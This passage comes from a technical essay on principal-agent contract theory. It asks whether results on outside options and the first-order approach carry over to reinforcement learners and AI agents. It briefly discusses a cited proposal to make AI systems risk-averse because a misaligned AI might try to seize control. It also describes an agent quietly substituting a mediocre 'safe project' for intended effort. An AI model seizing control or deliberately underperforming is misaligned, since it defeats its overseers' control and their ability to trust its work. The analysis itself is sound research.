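∫ [v(y) − v₀] s(y) f(y|a₀) dy = c′(a₀).

Pay never falls as the score rises, so v(y) − v₀ is never positive where the score is negative and never negative where it is positive. The integrand therefore cannot be negative anywhere, and dropping part of the range can only reduce the integral. Suppose the kink is at score q, and keep only the outputs that earn nothing. For these outputs v(y) is u(w₀), so

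[v₀ − u(w₀)] × Cap(q) ≤ c′(a₀),

where Cap(q) is the incentive capacity of all outputs with a score of at most q. As the outside option improves, v₀ rises while c′(a₀) stays the same, so Cap(q) has to shrink, and it can do so only if the kink moves to lower scores. The economic reason is that a well-paid agent has a lot to lose from falling to zero pay. If that fall were at all likely, the agent would want to work harder than the principal intends.

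For Gaussian output, Cap(q) is φ(t)/σ when the kink is t standard deviations below a₀. At λ = 250, the inequality guarantees that the kink is below about $43,000. The kink is actually at −$33,000, so the inequality gives the right direction but is far from exact.

The next step finds out which outputs can still make the agent's utility curve upwards. The probabilities add up to one at every action, so their second derivatives with respect to a add up to zero, and we can again subtract v₀:

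U″(a) = ∫ [v(y) − v₀] ∂²f(y|a)/∂a² dy − c″(a).

In the safe region the first factor is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive, so the region cannot add to U″ whatever the scheme pays there. Once the kink lies inside this region, it cannot add to U″ either.

Only outputs above a safe cutoff, q₁, can now contribute to U″. Let D be the rate at which v rises with the score at q₁. Above the cutoff v is a concave function of the score, so its slope there is never more than D, and v(y) differs from v₀ by at most D|s(y)|. It follows that

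U″(a) ≤ D × curvature − m.

If D is small enough, the rising cost of effort outweighs everything else and U″ is negative. When the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, D tends to zero as λ grows, because more pay hardly changes the agent's utility. With logarithmic utility, D equals μ/(λ + μq₁), and we need another way to bound it. Suppose the kink has moved to a score of q₀ or lower, with q₀ below q₁. Then wealth at q₀ is positive, so λ + μq₀ > 0. Hence λ + μq₁ > μ(q₁ − q₀), and D is less than 1/(q₁ − q₀). We can bring q₁ − q₀ as close to the safe width as we like, which is why the theorem compares curvature/width with m. In the Gaussian case, q₁ − q₀ can grow without limit, so the bound on D eventually falls as low as we need for the proof.

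The agent's utility is then concave over the whole range of actions, so the local condition is enough, as in Jewitt's argument.

### How high is high enough?

The theorem proves that a threshold exists but gives little information about where it is. In the running example the true threshold is $1,200, and the bound in the proof is extremely loose. Safe curvature is about 0.0000082 and m is 0.0000667, so the proof requires D to fall to about 8. For that, μ/λ must be below 5.5, but it is still 14.8 at λ = 1,000, which corresponds to a reservation wage of about $630,000. Beyond that point μ/λ falls so slowly that the reservation wage needed to satisfy the bound would have too many digits to write out.

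With other distributions, the logarithmic case may not apply. In the demonstration's exponential example, expected output equals effort, which ranges from $10,000 to $180,000. The exponential score cannot fall below −1/a₀, and the safe width is only about 0.0006. Curvature/width is more than a thousand times m, so the theorem does not guarantee a threshold. Azevedo and Wolff still found the approach broadly valid in this example.

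The evidence that moderate outside options are enough is therefore numerical. Azevedo and Wolff solved 25 specifications and compared each threshold with the monopsony wage, which is what the agent gets when no other employer competes for it. Except in specifications with Student-t outputs, the first-order approach was valid for outside options above a threshold at most slightly higher than that wage.

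The monopsony wage is a natural benchmark because even an agent with no alternative gets more than u(w₀) from any scheme that makes it work, since it could do nothing and still might be paid. If the outside option is worse than this level, the participation constraint has no effect on the true solution. The principal then keeps pay up only to stop the agent from giving up, a concern the relaxed problem leaves out. We should therefore expect the first-order approach to fail below the monopsony wage, and numerically there is little further failure above it.

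Gutiérrez (2024) found in *On the Range of Applicability of the First-order Approach to Agency Problems* that, for some parameter values, the standard solution of Holmström and Jewitt does not give the best scheme when reservation utility is below a threshold. Gutiérrez connects this failure with the absence of a fixed component in pay. A scheme with its kink at a high output also lacks a fixed component.

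The effect depends on how high the outside option is relative to the floor on the agent's final wealth. With logarithmic utility, doubling final wealth at every output of a relaxed scheme raises utility by log 2 everywhere. Adding a constant to utility does not change its covariance with the score, so the local condition still holds. The new scheme is the relaxed solution for an agent whose initial wealth and reservation wealth (initial wealth plus reservation wage) have both doubled. The kink is at the same output as before, and any temptation to give up is just as strong. In the running example, the first-order approach becomes valid when reservation wealth exceeds the floor by about 2.4 per cent, whether that floor is $50,000 or $5 million.

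Raising only the floor has the opposite effect to raising only the outside option. A higher floor softens the punishment for bad results, so pay above the kink has to rise more steeply to give the same incentive, and the kink moves to the right. Before Azevedo and Wolff, Kadan and Swinkels (2004) analysed in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments* how the floor and the outside option affect the position of the kink and the strength of incentives above it. The published version, by Swinkels, Kadan and Jewitt (2008), proved that an optimal scheme exists and is unique, and that limited liability or a minimum wage makes it resemble a financial option.

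Swinkels and Kadan (2013), in *On the Moral Hazard Problem without the First-Order Approach*, avoided the question of whether the first-order approach is valid. They worked out what it costs the principal when the minimum payment and the participation constraint both tighten slightly at the same time, and used the result to study how each affects the effort the principal chooses to induce. Their method therefore answers some questions about outside options even where the first-order approach fails, but it does not show when the approach works.

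### Why Student-t output is different

A high outside option helps only if giving up leads to results that count strongly against the agent. With Student-t output it may not. In Azevedo and Wolff's example the distribution has scale $20,000 and tail parameter 1.15, which makes extreme results so common that the variance is infinite. The score is

s(y) = 2.15(y − a₀)/(460 + (y − a₀)²),

with money in thousands. It is lowest, at −0.050, when output is about $78,600, and it climbs back to −0.021 at an output of zero. A modest shortfall suggests low effort, whereas a disaster is more likely to be bad luck. The relaxed scheme therefore pays more for an output of zero than for one of $78,600.

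Azevedo and Wolff found that in this example the approach fails at every reservation wage at which the principal makes a profit. Raising the reservation wage further would not help. The score never falls below about −0.050, so once λ is well above w₀ the scheme pays something at every output and has no kink. A higher λ then multiplies the agent's wealth by the same factor at every output, which under logarithmic utility leaves the utility difference between any two actions unchanged. The tangent approximation puts μ/λ at about 5. At that ratio, an agent that gives up loses roughly a tenth of a unit of utility from lower pay and saves a third of a unit in effort, however good its outside option is.

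The outputs with the lowest scores are in the middle of the range, not in the tail. For some of the available actions, the density at those outputs is concave in a, so there is no safe region of positive width. A tail parameter of 1.15 is extreme, and the distribution approaches the Gaussian as the parameter grows. But for any finite tail parameter, the score returns to zero in both tails, so the mechanism behind the theorem is missing.

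### Why the theorem fixes the intended action

A principal that can choose the intended action will usually ask for less effort as the outside option improves. Suppose first that it could observe effort. To compensate a logarithmic agent for an effort cost c(a), it has to multiply the agent's reservation wealth R by exp(c(a)). The extra cost of effort is therefore proportional to R, while the extra output is worth the same as before. In the running example the principal's best choice satisfies

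a exp(a²/30,000) = 15,000/R,

with R in thousands of dollars. That gives about $146,500 of effort when the reservation wage is zero, $80,500 when it is $100,000, and only $14,900 when it is $950,000.

A high outside option still pushes the principal toward lower effort when effort is hidden. If the lowest available action has a positive marginal cost and the outside option is good enough, the principal will ask for that action. A flat wage then satisfies every constraint, because the agent has no lower action to switch to. The first-order approach is valid in this case, but only because no incentive problem remains. Azevedo and Wolff fix a₀ in the interior, so their theorem concerns an agent that still needs an incentive to work. The theorem does not establish whether the principal would still want a₀ at such a high reservation utility.

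Another way to keep the problem interesting is to make the agent more valuable to the principal as its outside option improves, as Swinkels and Chade (2020) do in *The Moral Hazard Problem with High Stakes*. They find that the cost of inducing effort takes a simple limiting form and eventually becomes convex in effort, so the principal has a single best effort level. That level falls as the agent's wealth or outside option rises. They assume that the first-order approach is valid, so their result is not evidence that it is.

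They also show that the principal's wage bill approaches what it would be if effort were observable. To see why, suppose the agent has constant relative risk aversion γ. With wealth W, it needs about cW^γ in extra pay to make up for an effort cost of c, which is a fraction cW^(γ−1) of its wealth. As W grows, this fraction vanishes if γ is below 1 but stays constant under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), which their assumptions exclude. Hidden effort therefore remains expensive in Azevedo and Wolff's examples, even at reservation utilities where the approach is valid.

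In *Initiative*, Chade and Swinkels (2025) do obtain a result about validity. Their principal needs the agent both to work hard and to take on risky projects instead of safe ones, so the agent has one extra option that is not a level of effort. They use square-root utility, where γ is 1/2, as a benchmark because the agent's utility from pay is then linear in the evidence about its behaviour. If the benchmark scheme makes the intended action strictly best, so do the schemes for a wider class of utilities once the reservation utility is high enough.

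With Gaussian output and no extra option, the benchmark is easy to check. The average score at action a is (a − a₀)/σ², so expected utility from pay is linear in effort. Subtracting the convex effort cost leaves a concave function with a single peak. In other settings, one must verify the benchmark before using the result. Azevedo and Wolff's theorem doesn't depend on the benchmark and covers coefficients of 1 and above, which Chade and Swinkels' high-stakes analysis excludes.

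## Does the result carry over to agents that maximise expected reward?

The result does not carry over in the form that Azevedo and Wolff proved. They assume that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, and that this added utility eventually shrinks to zero. A standard reinforcement learner maximises expected total reward, so it is risk-neutral in reward and values a certain reward of 1 exactly as much as a 10 per cent chance of 10. Its utility function is a straight line, so each further unit of reward adds the same amount of utility.

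Their proof needs this curvature to show that the relaxed problem has a single solution. In the previous section, the principal chose the agent's utility v at each output to minimise k(v) − [λ + μs(y)]v, where k(v) is the final wealth that provides utility v. For a risk-neutral agent k(v) is just v, so the expression becomes

[1 − λ − μs(y)]v.

This is also a straight line, so it has no lowest point in its interior unless it is flat. The principal pays nothing where the bracket is positive and wants to pay without limit where it is negative. Where the bracket is zero, every payment is equally good.

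A binding participation constraint makes the bracket zero at every output. Adding a constant k to every payment raises the agent's utility by k at every action, so the principal can meet any reservation utility at one dollar per unit of utility (λ = 1) without changing how the agent compares actions. She can also satisfy the local condition without changing average pay (μ = 0), by moving pay from some outputs to others. The mechanism behind the theorem is then missing, because a risk-neutral agent doesn't care which outputs carry the extra pay when the outside option improves. The kink therefore need not move.

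### A worked example

Suppose output is exponential with mean a, effort costs a²/2, and the intended action is a₀ = 1. Actions start just above zero, and the agent has no initial wealth. The score at the intended action is y − 1 and the marginal cost of effort there is 1, so the local condition is

E[w(y)(y − 1)] = 1.

The scheme w(y) = y + k satisfies it. The agent's utility is a + k − a²/2, which has a single peak at a = 1, so the scheme also satisfies the global constraint.

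An agent offered a bonus b for any output above q earns it with probability exp(−q/a). When a = 1, this probability rises with a at the rate q exp(−q), so the local condition requires b = exp(q)/q. Such a bonus exists for every positive q, and its expected value at the intended action is 1/q.

| Scheme | Expected payment at a = 1 | Agent's utility at a = 1 | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = y | 1 | 0.5 | Works as intended |
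| 2.72 above q = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Works as intended |
| 3.69 above q = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Indifferent between a = 1 and giving up |
| 4.87 above q = 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Gives up |
| 13.65 above q = 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Gives up |

An agent that gives up gets a utility of about zero under all five schemes, since it has almost no chance of a bonus and almost no effort cost. Under a bonus scheme, the second derivative of the agent's utility at a = 1 is q − 3. At q = 2.5 this is negative, so the intended action is a local peak, with a utility of −0.1. As effort falls from a = 1 to zero, utility first drops to about −0.108 at a = 0.7 and then rises to about zero. Which peak a learner reaches may depend on where its training starts, but giving up yields 0.1 more utility. At q = 4 the second derivative is positive, so the intended action is a local minimum.

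### Every solution or some solution?

Suppose the reservation utility is 10. The principal can offer y + 9.5, or 10.1 plus the bonus of 4.87 for outputs above 2.5. Both schemes satisfy the local condition, give the agent exactly 10 at the intended action, and cost 10.5. The agent's utility is its average pay minus an effort cost of 0.5, so no acceptable scheme can cost less, and both schemes solve the relaxed problem. An agent that gives up gets 9.5 under the first scheme but 10.1 under the second, which is more than it gets from the intended action.

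The same pair exists at every reservation utility Ū of at least 0.5. The constants are Ū − 0.5 and Ū + 0.1, each scheme costs Ū + 0.5, and under the second the agent gains 0.1 by giving up. Any weighted average of the two schemes is also a solution, and those with more than about 80 per cent of the weight on the bonus scheme are bad too, because the agent cuts its effort to 0.2 or less.

The first-order approach is not valid here, however good the outside option, because validity requires *every* solution of the relaxed problem to solve the original one, and not all of them do. When the outside option is good enough, though, at least one solution does, and the proof does not depend on the exponential distribution. If a scheme makes the intended action globally best and gives the agent no more than its reservation utility, we can add a constant that brings the agent to exactly that utility.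 The new scheme costs Ū + c(a₀), the least that any acceptable scheme can cost, so it solves both problems.

A higher outside option still helps in this weaker sense, but only up to a point. In the example, the relaxed problem has solutions for every Ū above −0.5. When Ū is between −0.5 and 0, all of them fail because they leave the agent with less than it could get by doing nothing. When Ū is about 0 or higher, some of them work, but raising Ū further does not remove the ones that fail.

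Without a participation constraint, the relaxed problem has no solution, because the bonus scheme's cost, 1/q, keeps falling towards zero as the principal raises q and makes the bonus rarer and larger. The true cost is about 0.5, since the agent can always get about zero by doing almost nothing, so its pay must cover its effort. The first-order approach is then valid only because there are no solutions to check, and it underestimates the cost by the full amount of about 0.5.

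### How to choose among tied schemes

A designer who can use any of the tied schemes needs a rule that picks a good one. One such rule comes from imagining that the agent dislikes risk very slightly. The principal would then have to compensate it for the variance of its pay, so she would choose the scheme with the lowest variance. The local condition fixes the covariance between pay and the score at c′(a₀), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

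Var(w) ≥ c′(a₀)²/Var(s),

with equality only when pay is a linear function of the score. In the example, the lowest-variance scheme is y + k, which is the good one. Its variance is 1, compared with 1.79 for the bonus at q = 2.5.

The designer can apply this rule even though the learner is indifferent to variance. Under a scheme that is linear in the score, the agent's expected pay at action a is a constant plus a positive multiple of the average score at a. If that average is concave in a, the agent's utility has one peak, and the local condition is enough. Azevedo and Wolff use the same concavity condition to extend their theorem to agents whose relative risk aversion is below 1. For exponential output the average score is a − 1, which is linear and so meets the condition. For Student-t output the average score returns towards zero when effort is very low, so the guarantee no longer holds.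 The reservation utility must also be high enough for the linear scheme to stay at or above the floor, which in the example means at least 0.5.

A different reason to prefer linear pay is that an agent may be able to gamble. In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) study an agent that sees a provisional output and can then add mean-zero noise to it at no cost. Under the bonus scheme with q = 2.5, an agent with a provisional output of 1.25 would earn nothing, but swapping that output for an even chance of 0 or 2.5 raises its expected pay to about 2.4. A risk-neutral agent gambles wherever the pay curve bends upwards.

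Barron and colleagues prove that when such an agent is protected by limited liability, a linear scheme maximises the principal's profit. Average output equals effort in their model, so under a linear scheme the agent's payoff is a straight line minus a convex cost, which has a single peak. The chance to gamble therefore rules out the schemes for which the local condition is misleading. If gambling is costly, the best scheme bends upwards, though not enough to make the agent gamble, and it approaches a straight line as the cost of gambling falls to zero. A trained policy that can choose between a reliable method and a long shot may be in a similar position.

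### When the local condition excludes a good scheme

The local condition can exclude good schemes as well as admit bad ones. At a best action inside the interval, the agent's utility has zero slope only if it is differentiable there, and it may not be if effort changes which outputs are possible. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives the example of a secretary who screens out weak candidates, where more effort removes the bottom of the range of applicants.

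In his counterexample, output is effort plus an exponential random term with mean 1, so it can never be below a. Effort costs a²/2, the reservation utility is 1, and both parties are risk-neutral. The principal offers a bonus of 3/2 for any output of at least 1. The agent's utility is

- (3/2)exp(a − 1) − a²/2 when a is below 1,
- 3/2 − a²/2 when a is 1 or more.

At a = 1 the agent is certain to receive the bonus, so more effort cannot make it more likely. The agent's utility has a slope of 1/2 just below that point and −1 just above it. Because of this kink, the zero-slope condition does not hold at a = 1, even though it is the agent's unique best action. The scheme is also optimal for the principal, because it induces the effort that maximises total surplus and leaves the agent with exactly its reservation utility.

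Jiang shows that no bonus scheme of this kind satisfies both the local condition and the participation constraint. Someone who relied on the first-order approach would reject bonuses and instead pay the agent about 73 per cent of output. That gives the principal 0.464, whereas the bonus gives her 0.5.

The relaxed problem in this example has another optimal scheme, however, in which the principal keeps output up to 1/2 and pays the agent any excess. For efforts of at least 1/2, the agent's utility is a + 1/2 − a²/2, which has a smooth peak of 1 at a = 1. Efforts below 1/2 give it less than 1. The principal again gets 0.5. Relying on the local condition therefore leads to the wrong conclusion about whether a bonus is optimal, but not about how much the principal can get. Azevedo and Wolff's theorem avoids the issue by assuming that the same outputs are possible at every action.

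### Curvature from the reward function

A designer might try to restore risk aversion by training the learner on a concave function of some payment, such as its logarithm. Whether this helps depends on whether the designer bears the cost of that payment. The agent in the theorem is risk-neutral in units of utility, since it maximises the average of v, its utility from pay, minus its effort cost. The curvature is all in k(v), the amount the principal must pay to provide utility v.

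A reinforcement learner fits this version if v is its reward. The theorem requires each further unit of reward to cost the designer more than the last, but it doesn't require the learner to dislike risk. The cost condition holds if the designer pays in dollars and the learner is trained on the logarithm of its wealth. It fails if the payment is only a number in a computer, even if the learner is trained on the logarithm of that number, because the designer can increase the number at no cost.

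The designer can also create the cost artificially by choosing the scheme that minimises the average squared reward. A principal whose agent has square-root utility faces the same problem, since k(v) is then proportional to v². When the average reward is fixed, this scheme also has the lowest variance. The theorem's condition that reservation utility be high then means that the average reward must be far above the floor, and the designer can meet it equally well by lowering the floor.

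The table compares possible transformations, where w is the payment and w₀ is initial wealth. In each case the payment is costly, and the theorem's conditions on output and effort cost must also hold.

| Reward | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| w, cut off at a maximum B | No: it is a straight line up to the cap |
| Square root of w₀ + w | Yes, for Gaussian, exponential and several other common outputs |
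| log(w₀ + w) | Yes, if curvature/width is below m |
| 1 − exp(−αw) | Yes, if the safe region can supply enough incentive |
| An S-shaped (logistic) curve | Not if payments reach its lower half, where it bends upwards and rewards risk-taking |

A cap can still help for a different reason. In the exponential example without a participation constraint, if no reward can exceed B, the principal can't keep making the bonus rarer and larger. The relaxed problem then has a unique solution, which is to pay B above the cutoff q, where q is the larger solution of exp(q)/q = B. A cap below about 2.72 makes the intended action impossible to induce. With a cap between 2.72 and 3.69, q is at most 2 and the scheme works. With a cap of 4.87, the solution is the failing bonus at q = 2.5. The cap therefore makes the first-order approach valid for a risk-neutral learner only if it is tight. If a participation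 constraint binds, the ties return.

### Risk-sensitive objectives

The training method can change what the learner maximises instead of transforming each reward. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe earlier methods that train language models on this objective to avoid rare but severe harmful outputs. Those methods fix the degree of caution during training, whereas Liu and colleagues train a single model whose user can set it afterwards.

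CVaR falls outside the theorem because it is not the average of any utility function, and which outputs count as the worst depends on the agent's action. As with risk neutrality, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the CVaR and changes no comparison. Unlike risk neutrality, CVaR breaks the ties between schemes, because the principal pays for all outcomes while the agent counts only the bad ones, so pay in the best outcomes is wasted.

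The exponential example can be solved for an agent that maximises the average of its worst half of payments minus its effort cost. Any payment above the median does nothing for the agent, so the principal pays the same amount t for all good outputs. To create the incentive she cuts pay where the score is lowest, all the way to zero. The cheapest scheme therefore pays t unless output falls below a cutoff q. The two constraints give

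(Ū + 0.5)q + 0.5 exp(q) = 1 and t = exp(q)/(2q).

With a reservation utility of 1, the cutoff is 0.24 and t is 2.63. At the intended effort the agent misses the payment about 21 per cent of the time and gets a utility of 1, compared with about zero if it gives up. With a reservation utility of 10, the cutoff falls to 0.045, just as the kink moved towards lower outputs for the risk-averse manager. The relaxed problem has only one solution, and it works at every reservation utility from about zero upwards. This is only one example, but in it a risk-sensitive objective restores the pattern that was lost under risk neutrality.

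The result depends on the agent's risk aversion staying fixed. If a user makes the same agent risk-neutral, the scheme designed for a reservation utility of 1 induces an effort of only about 0.78.

### AI systems trained to be risk-averse

For reasons unrelated to contract theory, Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose to make AI systems risk-averse by training them to have diminishing marginal utility for resources such as money and computing time. They worry that an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might try to seize control. If it had an even chance of success, a risk-neutral system would refuse any offer of less than half of everything it could seize, while a risk-averse one would accept far less.

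They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with utility 1 − exp(−αw), where w is total wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. In their running example α is 0.01, and an agent with that utility function would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of an unlimited fortune.

The theorem covers CARA utility, but its condition on incentive capacity becomes harder to meet as initial wealth grows. With α = 0.01, a system that starts with $500 can gain only 0.7 per cent as much utility from unlimited pay as one that starts with nothing.

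A deeper difficulty is that, in the theorem, effort lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount, c(a), whatever its wealth. An agent with α = 0.01 would then need about 148 times as much money to do a small extra piece of work at a wealth of $500 as at zero. Thornley and MacAskill want to avoid this. They argue that a utility function over wealth describes only an agent's choices between gambles, not how hard it will work for a dollar, and they suggest training AI systems to work equally hard at any level of wealth.

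We can model such a system by counting effort as a loss of money, so its utility is 1 − exp(−α(w − c(a))). Adding k dollars to every payment then multiplies the exponential term by exp(−αk) at every action, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Once the scheme pays something at every output, a better outside option only adds a constant to the payments, as it does for a risk-neutral agent. Because the agent dislikes risk, the relaxed problem still has a preferred scheme, but the theorem does not establish that this scheme works. Training that succeeded on Thornley and MacAskill's terms would therefore produce an agent outside the theorem's assumptions. A learner trained on an exponential utility of its total reward would also fall outside them if that total already includes a deduction for tokens.

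The reward used in training also differs from the resources that a trained system may later receive. Thornley and MacAskill prefer real resources to points, because a system that is cautious about points might still be close to risk-neutral about everything else. The converse matters for reward shaping, because a model may make cautious choices about money while its training algorithm still maximises average points. Risk aversion about money could make the theorem relevant to paying a finished AI agent, but it adds no curvature to the training reward.

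Experiments suggest that developers can instil some risk aversion, though not yet with much precision. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model trained to choose cautiously at low stakes, remains cautious when the stakes are astronomical. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written description of a risk-averse character that includes the CARA formula with α = 0.01. An agent with that utility values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the description, and a second copy is trained without it to match the teacher's probabilities on open-ended decisions.

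They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing probabilities with words. The best-trained Qwen models chose the option that is optimal under CARA 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original test format. With the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check the *degree* of risk aversion, so it had learned to avoid risk without learning the utility function. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

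In these tests, a model chooses between gambles or allocates a budget. The tests don't measure how much payment it takes to make the model work harder, or whether that amount rises with its wealth. Dhoot and colleagues therefore provide evidence about the curvature of u, but not about the separate effort cost that the theorem also relies on.

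## Does it matter whether the agent can decline the task?

Yes, and it also matters when the agent can decline. In Azevedo and Wolff's model, the agent sees the scheme, accepts or declines it, and loses its outside option once it accepts. A better outside option forces the principal to offer more, and the theorem depends on that increase. A trained policy may have no chance to decline, or it may be able to drop out during the task or after seeing the result. In some of these cases, a better outside option makes the first-order approach less reliable.

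### When the agent cannot decline

A policy in ordinary training has to produce an output for every prompt, and the reward function scores a refusal like any other output. The participation constraint therefore disappears, leaving only the global incentive constraint. The policy could avoid the KL penalty by staying at its reference policy, but it would then receive whatever reward the scheme assigns to the reference policy's outputs. The value of this option therefore changes with the scheme, unlike a reservation utility.

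Azevedo and Wolff show that the relaxed scheme and its cost stay constant below a certain reservation utility. Above that point, the cost rises at an increasing rate. An agent that cannot decline the task is always in the constant-cost range, however good its alternatives would be. In their numerical experiments, the first-order approach fails most often in this range.

In the running example, removing the participation constraint sets λ to zero. The scheme then pays nothing until μs(y) exceeds the agent's initial wealth of $50,000. Solving the local condition shows that payments start at an output of about $124,000, well above average, and rise by about $2.05 for each additional dollar of output. The second derivative of the agent's utility is positive at the intended effort of $100,000, so that effort is a local minimum of its utility. The agent's best choice is about $3,000 of effort.

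The principal can avoid this by designing the scheme as if the agent could decline. The table gives the expected payment at the intended effort for several hypothetical reservation wages.

| Reservation wage assumed in the design | Expected payment | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,700 | Cuts effort to about $3,000 |
| $0 | $25,000 | Cuts effort to about $16,000 |
| $1,200 | $26,500 | Indifferent between the intended effort and $20,000–30,000 |
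| $18,600 | $51,000 | Works as intended |

Assuming a reservation wage of zero rules out no workable scheme, because any scheme that makes the agent work already gives it more than u(w₀). The cheapest workable scheme therefore costs at least $25,000. It costs at most about $26,500, because the scheme for a reservation wage of $1,200 works if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. Paying as if the constraint applied therefore adds at most $1,500, or 6 per cent, to the true minimum. Making the agent's utility concave everywhere, as in the theorem's proof, would cost about twice as much.

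The agent's freedom to refuse is therefore not essential in this example. It forces the principal to provide a certain amount of utility, but she could choose to provide that amount even if the agent could not refuse.

The remedy is weaker for a risk-neutral learner. In the exponential example from the previous section, the relaxed problem has no solution without a participation constraint. Requiring the intended action to give the agent a payoff of at least zero restores a solution and raises the calculated cost to the true one, 0.5. But good and bad schemes then tie again, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing among them.

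### When the agent accepts or refuses beforehand

The theorem covers this case, in which the participation constraint applies. An example is a manager who must resign from her old job to accept a new one.

The participation constraint requires the *intended* action to be at least as good for the agent as the outside option, but a real agent compares the outside option with the best action available under the scheme. Designers therefore can't rely on refusals to reveal a badly designed scheme. With a reservation wage of zero, the manager in the running example accepts the relaxed scheme because she plans to put in $16,000 of effort instead of $100,000.

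The agent also needs access to the terms before it decides whether to accept. A deployed AI agent could read them in its instructions. A policy in training usually doesn't receive the reward function as input, so it would have to learn from experience which schemes are worth accepting, as in some reinforcement-learning experiments with an acceptance stage.

### When declining is one of the available actions

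An agent may accept a task and then quietly do something else. Chade and Swinkels study this problem in *Initiative*. In one of their examples, the board of General Motors wants its chief executive to work hard and to favour electric vehicles over traditional ones. If the transition is slow, the board can't tell whether she avoided risk or had bad luck.

In their model the agent can choose any effort from an interval, or a safe project that requires no effort. The safe project has its own output density, f_s(y), and tends to produce middling results. The local condition cannot detect this temptation, because no small change of effort turns into the safe project. The principal therefore needs another constraint:

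U(w, a₀) ≥ ∫ u(w₀ + w(y)) f_s(y) dy.

The formula for pay gains one term. In the notation used so far, it becomes

1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μs(y) − ηr(y), where r(y) = f_s(y)/f(y|a₀).

Here η is the Lagrange multiplier on the new constraint, and r(y) measures how much more likely an output y is under the safe project than under the intended action. The scheme gives less reward for outputs that are typical of the safe project.

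An example in the paper has three possible outputs and an agent with utility √(2w) and a reservation utility of 1. The intended effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 and makes the outputs equally likely. Low effort doesn't lower its utility, but produces the lowest output three quarters of the time. If these were the only relevant choices, the cheapest scheme would give the agent utilities of about 0.42, 2.63 and 2.95 for the low, middle and high outputs. After subtracting the disutility of effort, the agent's expected utility from the intended effort would be 1, equal to its reservation utility.

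If the agent can also choose a safe project that takes no effort and always produces the middle output, the same scheme would give the agent 2.63 for choosing it, so the agent would do so. To prevent this, the principal has to change the three utilities to 0.63, 1 and 4.38, which raises the average payment from 2.63 to 3.42. Because moderate effort now costs her more, she may prefer to accept the safe project or ask for much more effort.

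A high outside option does not remove this temptation and can even create it. Suppose the manager in the running example could produce a fixed output without effort. The table shows the output at which she would be indifferent between this safe project and the intended effort under the ordinary relaxed scheme.

| Reservation wage | Safe output that makes the agent indifferent |
|---|---|
| $1,200 | $81,000 |
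| $18,600 | $55,000 |
| $120,000 | $47,000 |
| $630,000 | $46,000 |

When the reservation wage is $1,200, a safe output of $60,000 is below the kink and earns the agent nothing. At the higher reservation wages, the kink is further to the left, which deters the agent from giving up but also rewards mediocre results. The agent then prefers producing a safe $60,000 to making the intended effort.

With square-root utility we can see why no outside option is high enough. Once the floor stops mattering, the agent's utility from pay under the ordinary relaxed scheme is

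v(y) = Ū + c(a₀) + c′(a₀)s(y)/E[s²].

A better outside option adds the same amount at every output, so it cancels when the agent compares two actions. The safe project is better than the intended action whenever

c(a₀) + c′(a₀)E_s[s]/E[s²] > 0,

where E_s[s] is the average score under the safe project. Nothing in this condition depends on Ū.

The principal therefore has to include the safe project in her problem. Chade and Swinkels' high-stakes validity result assumes that she does, since its square-root benchmark includes the term −ηr(y). The result also requires that, under the benchmark, the agent's utility has a single peak at the intended effort and is strictly concave nearby. As the reservation utility rises, the schemes for a wider class of utility functions, measured in utility, become arbitrarily close to the benchmark, so the agent still strictly prefers the intended effort.

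That class excludes logarithmic utility, and the benchmark itself may fail. The extra term lowers pay for middling outputs, so pay may fall as output rises, in which case the standard conditions of Rogerson and Jewitt don't apply. Chade and Swinkels give sets of conditions that do. One combines a stronger version of Rogerson's condition, a positive μ and a safe project whose outputs lie far enough towards the lower end. Another requires the cost of effort to rise steeply enough. Their result therefore shows that a high outside option can keep a scheme valid if it already deals with the safe project, but not that a high outside option can replace the extra constraint.

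All this assumes that the safe project is hard to recognise. Chade and Swinkels rule out outputs that could come only from the safe project. An open refusal never occurs at the intended action, so r is infinite there and the principal can set the reward for it at the floor. A language model's explicit refusal is easy to recognise, but a vague answer that is seldom badly wrong resembles the safe project.

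### When the agent can fall back on its outside option afterwards

Some agents can wait for the result before deciding whether to leave. For example, a coding agent might run its tests, see them fail, and then collect a partial reward for reporting that it could not finish the task.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that access to a fallback of uncertain value always makes a decision-maker less risk-averse. If a result is worth v and the fallback turns out to be worth k, the agent gets the larger of the two, so the result's value beforehand is the average of max(v, k). This average rises by F(v) for each extra unit of v, where F(v) is the probability that the fallback is worth no more than v. Bad results therefore count for less, because the agent will probably take the fallback instead. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, a fallback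 could explain any observed decrease in risk aversion.

When the reward is money, the agent's effective coefficient of absolute risk aversion is its true coefficient minus G′/G, where G is the cumulative distribution function of the fallback's dollar value. Statisticians call G′/G the reverse hazard rate.

Suppose the agent's true coefficient is 0.01, as in Thornley and MacAskill's example, and all prizes lie below some maximum. If the fallback's value falls short of that maximum by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of $100, G′/G is also 0.01 and the agent behaves as if risk-neutral. If the mean shortfall is $50, G′/G is 0.02 and the agent seeks risk.

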